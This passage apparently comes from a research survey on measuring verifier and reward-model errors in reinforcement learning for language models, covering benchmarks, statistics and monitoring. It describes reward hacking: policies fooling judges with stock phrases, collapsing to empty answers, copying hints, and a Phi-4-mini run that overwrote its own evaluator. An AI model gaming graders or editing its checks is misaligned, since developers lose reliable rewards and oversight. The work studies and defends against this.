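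The labels used to test a verifier must come from another source, and even a few label errors can distort the result. Suppose a perfect verifier judges 1,000 responses, of which 800 are correct, and 2% of the labels are wrong. The labellers mark 16 correct responses as wrong and 4 wrong ones as correct. The verifier accepts 16 of the 212 responses labelled wrong, so its false-positive rate appears to be 7.5% when it is zero. Rechecking only the 20 responses on which the verifier and the labels disagree would fix this, but it would not reveal mistakes that the verifier and the labellers share.

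For questions of fact, Malik and colleagues dropped the items on which two language models disagreed, about 30% of the total. In mathematics, people checked every item because even leading models graded unreliably. Dropping disputed items gives cleaner labels, but it probably makes the test easier than real use.

### How many responses to label

False positives and false negatives do different kinds of damage, so each rate needs its own estimate and margin of error. If the true false-positive rate is *f*, a verifier rejects all of *n* independent wrong responses with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 300 responses and an *f* of 1%, that probability is about 5%. A verifier that accepts none of 300 wrong responses therefore has a false-positive rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. In general, when a verifier accepts none of *n* wrong responses, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate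 is about 3/*n*.

For Youden's J, which is the share of correct responses accepted (*T*) minus the share of wrong ones accepted (*F*), the 95% margin is approximately

±1.96 · √(*T*(1 − *T*)/*n*₁ + *F*(1 − *F*)/*n*₂)

Here *n*₁ is the number of correct responses and *n*₂ is the number of wrong ones. With 200 of each and a 10% error rate on both, the square root is √(0.09/200 + 0.09/200), or 0.03, so J is 0.80 plus or minus 0.06.

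These margins assume that responses are independent, but responses to the same prompt are not, because a verifier that misjudges one will often misjudge the others. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which a checker's failures on eight responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53. The usual correction divides the number of responses by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number per prompt and ρ is the correlation. Here the divisor is 4.7, so 200 responses to 25 prompts provide about as much evidence as 42 independent ones. If the correct and the wrong responses both came in such groups, the margin on J would grow from 0.06 to 0.13. Labeling one response to each of many prompts is better.

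A strong policy writes few wrong responses, so finding 200 of them by labelling at random can be expensive. Verdicts are usually much cheaper than labels, and the developer can use them to decide what to label. Suppose a verifier accepts 70% of a large sample. The developer labels 200 accepted responses and finds 10 wrong (5%), then labels 200 rejected ones and finds 40 correct (20%). Applied to the whole sample, these shares give:

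| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (70% of responses) | 66.5% | 3.5% |
| Rejected (30% of responses) | 6.0% | 24.0% |

The false-positive rate is 3.5/27.5, or 13%, and the false-negative rate is 6/72.5, or 8%. These differ from the 5% and 20% the developer observed directly. The false-positive rate is based on only ten mistakes, so it is quite uncertain.

The developer should then break both rates down by difficulty, format and language, because an average can hide errors concentrated in one group, such as hard questions or answers in Japanese. Estimates for small groups are imprecise, however. If a verifier rejects 5 of 50 correct answers in some language, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. It helps to choose the groups in advance and label enough responses in each, since some of the groups in a large set of small ones will look bad by chance.

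### How the main reward-model benchmarks work

A benchmark is a fixed, public test set. RewardBench (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, covering ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Many of the pairs came from existing chat evaluations, and others pair a correct program with a buggy one. The score is pairwise accuracy.

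RewardBench has become less informative over time. In benchmarks of this kind, the better response often comes from a stronger model, so a reward model can score well by recognising that model's style. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and on their newer benchmark agreed less closely for other groups' reward models than for ones they had trained themselves. Gupta and Joshi report that a checklist-based judge was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models but trained better policies.

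Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to separate substance from style in *RM-Bench*. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the responses, good and bad, so a reward model can't easily tell them apart by their author's style. The errors are often small. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

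Each response in RM-Bench comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every style of the correct response with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. The reward model with the highest average chose the correct response 89.0% of the time when it was more elaborate, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when the wrong response was more elaborate. For mathematics, the last figure was only 28.4%, so style often outweighed correctness.

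Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, tests reward models in two ways. The first measures how well a reward model agrees with ordinary users, using 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two unnamed models. The second measures whether a reward model can find a correct response among the mistakes a model naturally makes, using 2,555 prompts with answers that a program can check, each with 32 responses from the same model.

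RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In most of its six areas, the reward model must give the highest score to the one right response among four, so random guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% when there are only two responses. Leading reward models score at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. One area also tests the gaps between scores. For a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow", every correct answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among right ones. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green" would push a policy to answer only "red".

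Newer benchmarks cover narrower qualities. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used 2,830 questions, each with a list of what a particular user wanted from the answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met these wishes and one that avoided them. The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.9%, by Gemini 3 Flash, which was judging its own writing. In the main test, the reward models received no information about the user. Some of their correct choices probably reflect general quality, since human raters scored the responses that avoided the user's wishes somewhat lower for helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 against 4.9 to 5.0.

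### How well benchmark scores predict results

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* treats correlation with the trained policy's performance as one criterion of a benchmark's quality. Several teams have measured this correlation for their own benchmarks. The last column of the table gives a rough 95% range calculated from the number of data points.

| Benchmark | Outcome | Data points | Correlation | Rough range |
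|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | PPO | 12 | 0.21 | −0.41 to 0.70 |
| RM-Bench | PPO | 12 | 0.55 | −0.03 to 0.85 |
| PPE | DPO, judged by users | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Personalized RewardBench | Best-of-16 | 6 | 0.26 (rank) | −0.70 to 0.88 |
| Personalized RewardBench | PPO | 6 | 0.37 (rank) | −0.63 to 0.91 |

Only the best-of-16 result for RewardBench 2 is precise. Liu and colleagues used only four reward models to support their claim that RM-Bench correlates strongly with policy performance. Their p-values, 0.07 for RM-Bench and 0.51 for RewardBench, are consistent with 12 data points, presumably the four models in each of three task areas. Points that share a reward model are not independent, so the true ranges are probably wider than those in the table. These data are not enough to show that RM-Bench predicts policy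 performance better than RewardBench.

Ma and colleagues' correlations are weak and come from six reward models. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual test. They report narrow confidence intervals, but these are for each model's accuracy on the benchmark, not for the correlation with policy performance. Their benchmark had higher correlations than two earlier personalised ones, whose rank correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.14, but six models are too few to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

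Frick and colleagues ran the most realistic test. Nine reward models each scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers turned each model's scores into preference pairs and used them to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. Chatbot Arena users then compared the resulting policies blind, casting 12,190 votes. Five policies scored higher than the original model, and four scored about the same.

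Pairwise accuracy on the human votes predicted these results best. A reward model's accuracy in its worst category predicted them better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area. The correlation of 0.77 may be too high, because the researchers compared many measures on the same nine policies.

For the same nine reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with users' ratings of the policies. This does not mean that a low RewardBench score is a good sign, because the researchers had picked popular reward models that all did well on RewardBench. The remaining differences in score were small and could reflect tuning to the benchmark more than real quality. With only nine models, the correlation could also be negative by chance.

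### When the reward model and policy have different origins

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 by using reward models for both selection and training. For selection, Tülu 3 8B SFT, an early stage of the Tülu 3 model, wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and each of 113 reward models picked one. For training, they used PPO to train the same policy separately with each of 17 reward models. The policy scored 54.1 before this training. The table groups the 17 reward models by how they relate to the policy.

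| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tülu 3, with similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 built on Tülu 3, with reversed preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 2 built on Tülu 3, with different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they are not comparable. The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selection. In training, they improved the policy by at most 2.3 points, while the nine well-matched reward models improved it by 5.4 to 6.6. If we exclude the three reward models trained on reversed preferences, the correlation between benchmark score and outcome is about +0.7 for best-of-16 and −0.7 for PPO. The exact figures depend on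 the mix of reward models, but the change of sign shows that a ranking for selection can badly mislead someone choosing a reward model for training.

Other benchmarks have the same fault as RewardBench 2. The three Llama-based models also scored highest of the 17 on RewardBench, RM-Bench and the checked answers in PPE.

Among the nine well-matched reward models, the benchmark score made almost no difference to the results of PPO. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score. Malik and colleagues report only the best checkpoint from several training settings, which may hide differences in how easily each reward model was overoptimised. The benchmark did identify very bad reward models, so a reasonable score seems necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

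The difference in origin that mattered was surprisingly small, since Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started from the same base model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues do not establish why this difference hurts. They also used only one policy, so the Llama-based reward models might be worse for training in general. Training a Llama policy with both kinds of reward model would test this.

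They advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and use it to train one from their own policy's model, instead of downloading the high-scoring one. Biases that the reward model and the policy share may then be harder to train away.

### Why selection and training need different tests

Best-of-n doesn't change the policy, so a developer can test selection under the conditions in which it will run. Frick and colleagues do this with the 32 responses per prompt in PPE. Once every response has a label, a developer can calculate the expected accuracy of best-of-n for any n up to 32 by counting, without sampling more responses.

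Suppose a reward model scores four responses to a prompt, and from highest to lowest score they are wrong, right, right and wrong. A single random draw is right half the time. Best-of-2 picks the higher-scoring response from a pair. Of the six possible pairs, the top response has the highest score in three, the second in two and the third in one, so best-of-2 is also right half the time. Best-of-3 is right one time in four, and best-of-4 is never right. A plot of this accuracy against the number of samples, averaged over many prompts, shows where drawing more samples stops helping. On the programming problems in PPE, accuracy with many of the reward models fell as the number of samples grew.

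The policy and the questions should still match real use. Frick and colleagues generally dropped prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of responses were correct. This removes the hard questions, where false positives do the most harm. Malik and colleagues chose a weak policy for their best-of-16 test because stronger ones answered correctly too often to reveal differences between reward models, so their correlation of 0.87 may not hold for a stronger policy.

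A verifier used for training is harder to test because the policy soon writes responses that were not in the test set. A verifier with a large lead on a fixed test may therefore produce a policy that is only slightly better. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify on fixed answers, but that using it as the reward produced a policy only 0.8 points better. A fixed test can rule out bad verifiers, but the developer also has to find out what happens when a policy optimises against the ones that remain.

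### Checks that fixed test sets miss

Some checks need no human labels because the developer knows the right verdict in advance. For example, the developer can rewrite correct answers without changing their value, as in Xin's audit, and count how many the verifier rejects. The rewrites should include the forms that the policy uses, since a standard list can miss formats particular to one model.

Empty responses, single symbols and stock phrases are just as easy to test with, since the verifier should reject them all. Gupta and Joshi report average false-positive rates on these responses of 80.6% with Llama-3-70B as the judge, 66.8% with Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6% with GPT-4o and 6.0% with o1. In one training run against a vulnerable judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

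Wrong answers that look right take more work to produce. Developers often make them by inserting errors into correct text, but this may make the verifier look better than it is. When Malik and colleagues built their factual questions, naturally occurring errors were harder for reward models to detect than errors that a model had been told to make. The policy's own wrong answers are therefore the best source, especially those it gives often. Near misses, such as a number that is off by one or a program that fails on a single unusual input, are also worth including.

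For programming tasks, a small audit can show which test suites need repair. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem before training. Gupta and Joshi report that these samples predicted where the tests would reward wrong code during training. They also report that repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of these false positives. A developer can also have a model search for wrong programs that pass the tests. Rajan did this, and his automated repair process then fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60.

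A developer learns more when a verifier fails one of these checks than when it passes. Li and colleagues found misleading phrases and fine-tuned judges to reject them, which prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives in their experiments. But Gupta and Joshi report that a new search still found phrases that the improved judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. In another case, a policy trained against a process reward model exploited it, even though the model had resisted deliberate attacks.

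A trial run can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. The developer steers the policy with the new verifier for a while and has an independent judge score samples of the policy's output. The verifier's own score can't reveal these faults because it almost always rises under optimisation, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes.

Testing a verifier with best-of-n, where it picks the highest-scoring of several responses, takes less compute than a trial that trains a policy. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), three reward models picked from up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a separate reward model then scored their choices. The separate model gave its lowest scores to the choices of the reward model that had scored its own choices highest. Best-of-n can't reveal faults in a verifier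 that the policy would reach only after training.

A short training run can miss faults too. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' rubric experiments, policies learned to exploit six biases, but only two would have shown up within 100 steps. A trial can also miss a fault by chance. One judge led half of the policies Li and colleagues trained with it to collapse, so a single trial would have missed the problem half the time, and three trials would have missed it one time in eight.

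The independent judge should come from a different source than the verifier, but it may still miss some problems. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that learned from their training judges to produce responses that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation. These policies reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing test. People should therefore read some of the outputs themselves.

### What to report

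Gupta and Joshi propose a list of details that studies of verifiers should report, so that others can compare the results. The last column of the table is an assessment of the evidence for each group of items.

| Subject | What to report | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Version, settings, how it extracts answers; separately, the grader used for final results | Strong |
| Verifier errors | Both error rates, or J with a margin, on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training; whether errors are random or systematic; tests with misleading responses | Strong, except for the end of training |
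| Training | An independent score beside the reward; repeated runs; final and best checkpoints; success over one and several attempts | Strong, except for advice on entropy |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparisons with random and format-only rewards; recent benchmarks; results by category | Strong |
| Rewards without an answer key | The share of rewards that are correct, as well as the share of labels | Moderate |
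| Data | Checked reference answers; example solutions filtered by true reward; published verdicts and code | Strong for reference answers, limited for filtering |

A verifier's settings are worth reporting because two configurations of one checker disagreed on half of Xin's rewrites. Gupta and Joshi add that the method of extracting answers can alone shift scores on a mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points. Without these details, another team could use nominally the same verifier and get quite different errors.

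There is also good evidence, from both controlled experiments and natural failures, for measuring error rates separately and using an independent score. There is less evidence for measuring a verifier again at the end of training. Gupta and Joshi call it a hypothesis that checkers with reference answers become less reliable as the policy changes, because the main evidence comes from a judge without reference answers and outside reinforcement learning. Measuring again is still worthwhile, partly because it would test this hypothesis.

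Using more than one model family matters because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and some Qwen models improved even with random rewards. Comparing the verifier with a random reward and with a reward that only checks the format shows how much of the improvement comes from judging correctness.

Some items in the protocol have much less evidence behind them. The survey gives no figures to support the warning against treating entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's choices are, as a sign of healthy training. The advice to filter example solutions comes mainly from one study, in which six models learned from examples, only 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six then began to exploit the verifier within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. This result is a reason for caution, but it isn't enough to show how common the problem is.

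For rewards without an answer key, a developer needs both of the figures in the table, because they can differ widely.

The protocol requires a margin of error but no minimum sample size, so a study could comply with 20 labelled responses and a margin too wide to be useful. It also focuses on verifiers that accept or reject responses. For a reward model, a developer would also need to report how widely the scores vary across the policy's responses and which model the reward model was built from.

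## Can a verifier's errors be found while it is in use?

A verifier's error rates are averages over the responses it judges, so they can change during training even if the verifier doesn't. Suppose a verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers that contain an arithmetic slip and 60% of wrong answers that rest on a plausible misreading of the question. If 90% of the policy's mistakes are slips before training, the false-positive rate is 7.8%. Training removes many of the slips because the verifier rejects them. If slips then make up only 30% of the remaining mistakes, the false-positive rate rises to 42.6%, but a developer who tested the verifier only before training would still believe it was about 8%. To discover the change, the developer needs some information about correctness that doesn't come from the verifier.

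### How far error rates can shift

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how a judge's error rates depend on which model wrote the answers. They used 15 language models as both writers and judges, on 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 questions that test knowledge and reasoning. The judges had no reference answers, and each wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

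Judges accepted a larger share of wrong answers when a stronger model had written them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B, which are the two figures given earlier. Its Youden's J on Qwen3-32B's answers could therefore be at most 0.17, even if it accepted every correct one. The comparison used only problems that every model sometimes got wrong, so the stronger models' mistakes did not come from a harder set of problems.

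Zhou and colleagues had a judge model search about 99,000 wrong answers for obvious mistakes (contradictions, basic arithmetic errors and missing final answers) and found them less often in answers from stronger models. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the chance that two randomly chosen primes have an even sum. It noted that some pairs have an odd sum, but then counted those pairs as even and answered 100%. The judge caught the contradiction. Wrong answers from stronger models more often follow consistently from one early mistake.

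Faulty reference answers may exaggerate the effect. If the reference is wrong, a strong model's correct answer counts as a mistake, and a judge that rightly accepts it appears to be wrong. A weak model's answer to the same problem is more likely to be actually wrong.

False rejections depended mainly on how hard the problem was. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which goes wrong when they can't solve it. For example, GPT-4o rejected a correct answer of 1/3 to a probability problem because it had worked out 1/5. On hard problems, 39.1% of its false rejections contained this kind of mistake. This could slow learning late in training. As the policy improves and the verifier accepts every answer in a group for easy problems, more of the learning has to come from hard problems, where such a judge is most likely to reject correct answers.

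Zhou and colleagues compared finished models and did no reinforcement learning. The shift during training could be smaller, because training usually changes a policy less than Llama-3.1-8B differs from Qwen3-32B. It could also be larger, because reinforcement learning directly rewards the wrong answers that the judge accepts. Gupta and Joshi found no study that measured how often a policy produces exploitable false positives as it changes. In a related result they mention, a process reward model trained in advance lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on.

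### When reward rises while correctness falls

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin analyse how wrongly accepted responses, which they call hacks, spread during training. They divide responses into correct ones, hacks and rejected ones, and assume that the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct response.

Let *a* be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, which is also the average reward, and *h* the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of all responses that are correct is then *a*(1 − *h*). If *a* is 60% and *h* is 30%, 42% of responses are correct. Now let acceptance rise to 65%. If *h* rises to 33%, the correct share goes up to 43.6%, but if *h* rises to 40%, it drops to 39%. The reward is the same in both cases. In general, correctness falls when

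*a* · d*h*/d*t* > (1 − *h*) · d*a*/d*t*

The left side of the inequality is the correctness lost as errors displace correct responses among the accepted ones, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance. Moya and colleagues treat training as continuous and exact, so the reward never falls. Under this assumption, reward rises while correctness falls whenever the inequality holds.

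Whether *h* grows depends on how the policy's parameters link the three groups. An update that makes one response more likely also changes the probability of others. Let *C*, *W* and *R* be the gradients of the log probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses, meaning the directions in which to change the parameters to make each group more common as fast as possible. Then

d/d*t* log(accepted errors / correct responses) = *a*(1 − *a*) · [(*W* − *C*)·(*C* − *R*) + *h*‖*W* − *C*‖²]

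The term (*W* − *C*)·(*C* − *R*) is the *leakage*. It is positive if a change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct ones. For example, correct answers might be neater than rejected ones, and accepted errors neater still. Rewarding correct answers then makes the policy neater, which favours the accepted errors most. If the accepted errors are less neat than the correct answers, the leakage is negative, and the same change favours the correct answers over the accepted errors.

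The term *h*‖*W* − *C*‖² is the *hack bias*. Accepted errors are rewarded too, so they shift the update towards more of the same errors, in proportion to their share. The hack bias is never negative and grows with *h*, so accepted errors can spread faster as they become more common.

Moya and colleagues tested the formula on a contextual bandit, a learning problem in which the policy chooses from a fixed list of responses to each prompt. At the start, the leakage was −1 and ‖*W* − *C*‖² was 4, so the bracket equalled 4*h* − 1. Accepted errors should therefore become more common relative to correct responses if *h*, their share of what the verifier accepts, is above 25%. When *h* started at 10%, reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose for a while and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout, although the reward kept rising.

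Rejected responses also affected the result, although they received no reward. The researchers started *h* at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected responses, which changed the initial leakage. Correctness soon began to fall when the initial leakage was +1, fell later when it was −1, and kept rising when it was −3. Two policies with the same reward and the same share of accepted errors can therefore develop quite differently.

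The formula helps explain reward hacking but can't serve as a warning system by itself. All its terms change during training, and a developer can't calculate them without knowing which accepted responses are wrong.

### Why the training record cannot reveal accepted errors

A training run produces a record of prompts, responses, verdicts and policy updates. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can reliably detect accepted errors from this record alone, however complete it is.

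Suppose two designers train the same starting policy with the same random numbers, using the earlier verifier that accepts any answer containing "1/2". The first designer counts "1/4 or 1/2" as correct, and the second counts it as wrong. The policy starts with the same responses in both runs, so the verdicts and updates are the same, and so are the next responses. The two records are therefore identical at every step, but only the second designer's run contains accepted errors. Any alarm calculated from the record goes off in both runs or in neither, so its chance of detecting errors equals its chance of a false alarm.

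A developer can know that some accepted responses are wrong without knowing which ones. Suppose the verifier accepts some fractions and some decimals, and the developer knows that one group is wrong. The record is the same whichever group it is. A monitor that relies on this record will be right in one case and wrong in the other, whether it labels a particular fraction correct or wrong. Its probabilities of error in the two cases therefore add up to 100%, so in at least one case the probability is 50% or more.

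For the same reason, no training method that uses only this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. If the fractions are wrong, the method has to make fractions rarer without making decimals rarer. If the decimals are wrong, it has to do the reverse. The method makes the same update in both cases, and no update can meet both requirements.

The result also applies to the KL penalty. If the policy's divergence from the starting model is *K* nats, the share of all responses that are wrong but accepted can change by at most √(*K*/2), so a divergence of 0.02 nats keeps it within 10 percentage points of its starting value. But the penalty also limits improvement, and if the starting model often made such errors, a policy that stays close to it will too.

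In the bandit, Moya and colleagues tried another penalty, which discourages steep changes in reward. They evaluated the same runs under two opposite labellings, A and B, so that the correct responses under one were the accepted errors under the other. Without the penalty, every recorded update both reduced errors and preserved correct responses under B, while none did both under A. With the strongest penalty, no update did both under B, and fewer than a quarter did under A. Adjusting the penalty only changed which labelling the updates suited.

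### What a developer can still learn from the record

The proofs concern guarantees that hold for every labelling consistent with the verdicts. Developers usually know enough to exclude many of these labellings. For example, an empty response is never a correct answer to a mathematics problem, so a sudden rise in accepted empty responses is clear evidence of a fault. Helff and colleagues' renaming test relied on similar knowledge.

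The shape of the reward curve is much less informative. The reward surged both when Huang and colleagues' policy began to submit meaningless text and when Sun and colleagues' policy learned to solve its puzzles. To tell the two apart, a developer would have to read the responses or have good reason to trust the tests.

The impossibility proofs do not need the assumption that the verifier has no false negatives, because a verifier that might also reject correct responses leaves even more possible labellings to rule out. The assumption matters more for controlling errors. Without it, correctness can fall even as accepted errors become rarer, because the policy may stop writing correct responses that the verifier wrongly rejects.

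The verifier may also change during training. A developer who adds better tests brings in new information about correctness, but in some programming tasks the policy can change the verifier itself. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which Phi-4-mini, a small language model, could overwrite the program that evaluated it. Its attempts failed at first and became less common, but later succeeded. The policy eventually exploited the evaluator 99.9% of the time and solved only 1.2% of tasks on the first attempt. A developer who checked while the attempts were less common would have been falsely reassured. Developers could still detect this kind of exploit by logging changes to the evaluator, since they know the policy should not be editing it.

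### Correcting training with audited labels

An *audit* establishes whether an accepted response is really correct, for example by having an expert check it. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct each training update. Let *g* be the direction that raises the reward fastest, and *w* the direction that raises the probability of accepted errors fastest, as estimated from the audits. The simplest correction subtracts a multiple of *w* from the update. This *raw* correction can also make correct responses rarer, because they depend on the same parameters. The *projected* correction avoids this by first removing the part of *w* that lies along *g*:

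*v* = *w* − (*g*·*w* / ‖*g*‖²) · *g*

update = *g* − *λv*

The number *λ* sets the strength of the correction. Since *v* is at right angles to *g*, subtracting it does not change how fast acceptance rises at that moment. Every accepted response is either correct or an accepted error, so any probability that the correction takes from the errors goes to correct responses. Accepted errors become rarer when *λ*‖*v*‖² is greater than *g*·*w*, the rate at which the reward alone would make them more common. If errors can be reduced only by also reducing acceptance, *v* is zero and the correction has no effect.

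The developer can audit a random sample of accepted responses instead of all of them. If each one has a 25% chance of an audit and every error found counts four times, the estimate of *w* is still right on average, though noisier. It is no longer right on average if some kinds of accepted response have no chance of an audit.

Moya and colleagues tested both corrections on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, using rules in the prompt. The verifier checked only the last two of the 12 digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the correct last pair, so the model could get the full reward by copying the hint. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with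 16 responses per round. The table shows averages over five runs on 32 test prompts.

| Training | Accepted responses audited | Accepted by the verifier | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | None | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | 100% | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| | 50% | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| | 25% | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| GRPO with raw correction | 100% | 99.7% | 98.4% |
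| | 50% | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| | 25% | 99.5% | 96.1% |

All the trained policies earned almost the same reward, but their accuracy ranged from 2.2% to 98.4%. With the projected correction, auditing a quarter of accepted responses instead of all of them reduced the average number of audits per run from 293 to 72 and lowered accuracy by only about two points.

The projection made the correction work faster but did not improve the final result. After five rounds with full auditing, accuracy on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with the projected correction and 65.6% with the raw one. The bandit experiments gave a clearer reason to use the projection. In those experiments, the raw correction at first reduced correct responses along with the errors, while the projected one increased correct responses throughout.

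These results come from a small task with a planted fault and perfect audit labels. Before GRPO began, about 39% of the model's responses were errors that the verifier accepted, so the audits found many examples from the first round. Seventy-two audits would probably miss an exploit that appeared in one accepted response in a thousand. Moya and colleagues did not test the simpler remedy of giving audited errors a reward of zero. If the developer audits every accepted response, that remedy amounts to training with a perfect verifier. Egashira and colleagues found that even occasional use of a perfect verifier repaired much of the damage. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of correct labels than for this way of using them.

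Auditing a quarter of accepted responses would also take a lot of human labor in a larger run. For example, a run of 1,000 steps with 1,024 responses per step and an acceptance rate of 80% would require about 205,000 audits. At two minutes per audit, this would take about 6,800 hours.

### Cheaper checks during training

Detecting whether errors are becoming more common takes far fewer labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of accepted responses that are wrong, using the usual significance test, a developer has to label about 430 accepted responses at each of two points in training, which takes about 14 hours per sample. A collapse in which half of the accepted responses are wrong is much easier to detect. A sample of ten will then contain at least three errors 95% of the time, compared with about 1% when only 5% of accepted responses are wrong.

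The checks also have to be frequent. Gupta and Joshi report that when Li and colleagues' policies collapsed into giving empty answers, the behavior became fixed within about 170 training steps. A developer who checked every 500 steps would have discovered the collapse long after it happened.

*Held-out tests* are tests that the developer runs on the policy's outputs but does not use to compute the reward. They cost little to run, but someone has to write them, and added tests often reject correct programs. Because of these wrong rejections, a change in the gap between the reward and the held-out score is more informative than the gap's size. The gap stayed steady in Zhang's programming experiment, where the policy did not get worse, but widened in Helff and colleagues' puzzles as the policy turned to listing names. If the developer starts to reward passing the held-out tests, the policy can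 learn to exploit their flaws too, and the developer will need new tests.

A second judge can check many more responses than people can. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o used an average of 193 tokens per problem to check a smaller model's answers, compared with 482 to solve the problems itself. Judging only a sample of the responses takes even less computation.

People, held-out tests and second judges can reveal wrong responses that the verifier accepted, because they add information that the training record lacks. A second judge helps only if there is good reason to trust its verdicts where the verifier fails. If both accept the same wrong responses, the second judge adds no information about those responses, and the argument about the two designers applies again.

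### When the second judge is fooled too

Second judges have caught some serious failures, such as the meaningless text that GPT-4o rejected in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Plausible mistakes are harder to catch. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, nearly all the judges, including those that reasoned at length before giving a verdict, accepted more wrong answers as the writers got stronger. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B each rejected fewer than half of the strongest writer's wrong answers to the reasoning questions, and GPT-4o rejected fewer than Qwen did. A more capable second judge may therefore help very little once the policy has become strong.

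Judges also have weaknesses that a policy could exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that Li and colleagues searched each judge's own likely outputs for words and symbols that would make it accept wrong answers. The search raised the false-positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. That is an upper limit, since a policy might never find the same triggers. More realistic additions to a response produced false-positive rates of 27.5% to 58% for judges built on Llama, and at most 23% for those built on Qwen or Gemma. A second judge from another model family might therefore catch an exploit that works on the first. It won't always do so, since some policies learned to fool both their training judges and a stronger evaluation judge.

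People should label some responses that both the verifier and a second judge accept, as well as those on which they disagree, because both can miss the same error. Suppose the verifier accepts 10,000 responses and the second judge rejects 600 of them. People label 100 of the 600 and find that 70 are wrong, which suggests about 420 errors. They also label 200 of the 9,400 responses that both accepted and find four wrong, which suggests another 188. By these estimates, the second judge missed almost a third of the verifier's errors. But the figure of 188 is very uncertain because it is based on only four mistakes, and the true number could be anywhere from about 50 to 470. Narrowing that range requires more human labels, or a third judge that people have already shown to make different mistakes.
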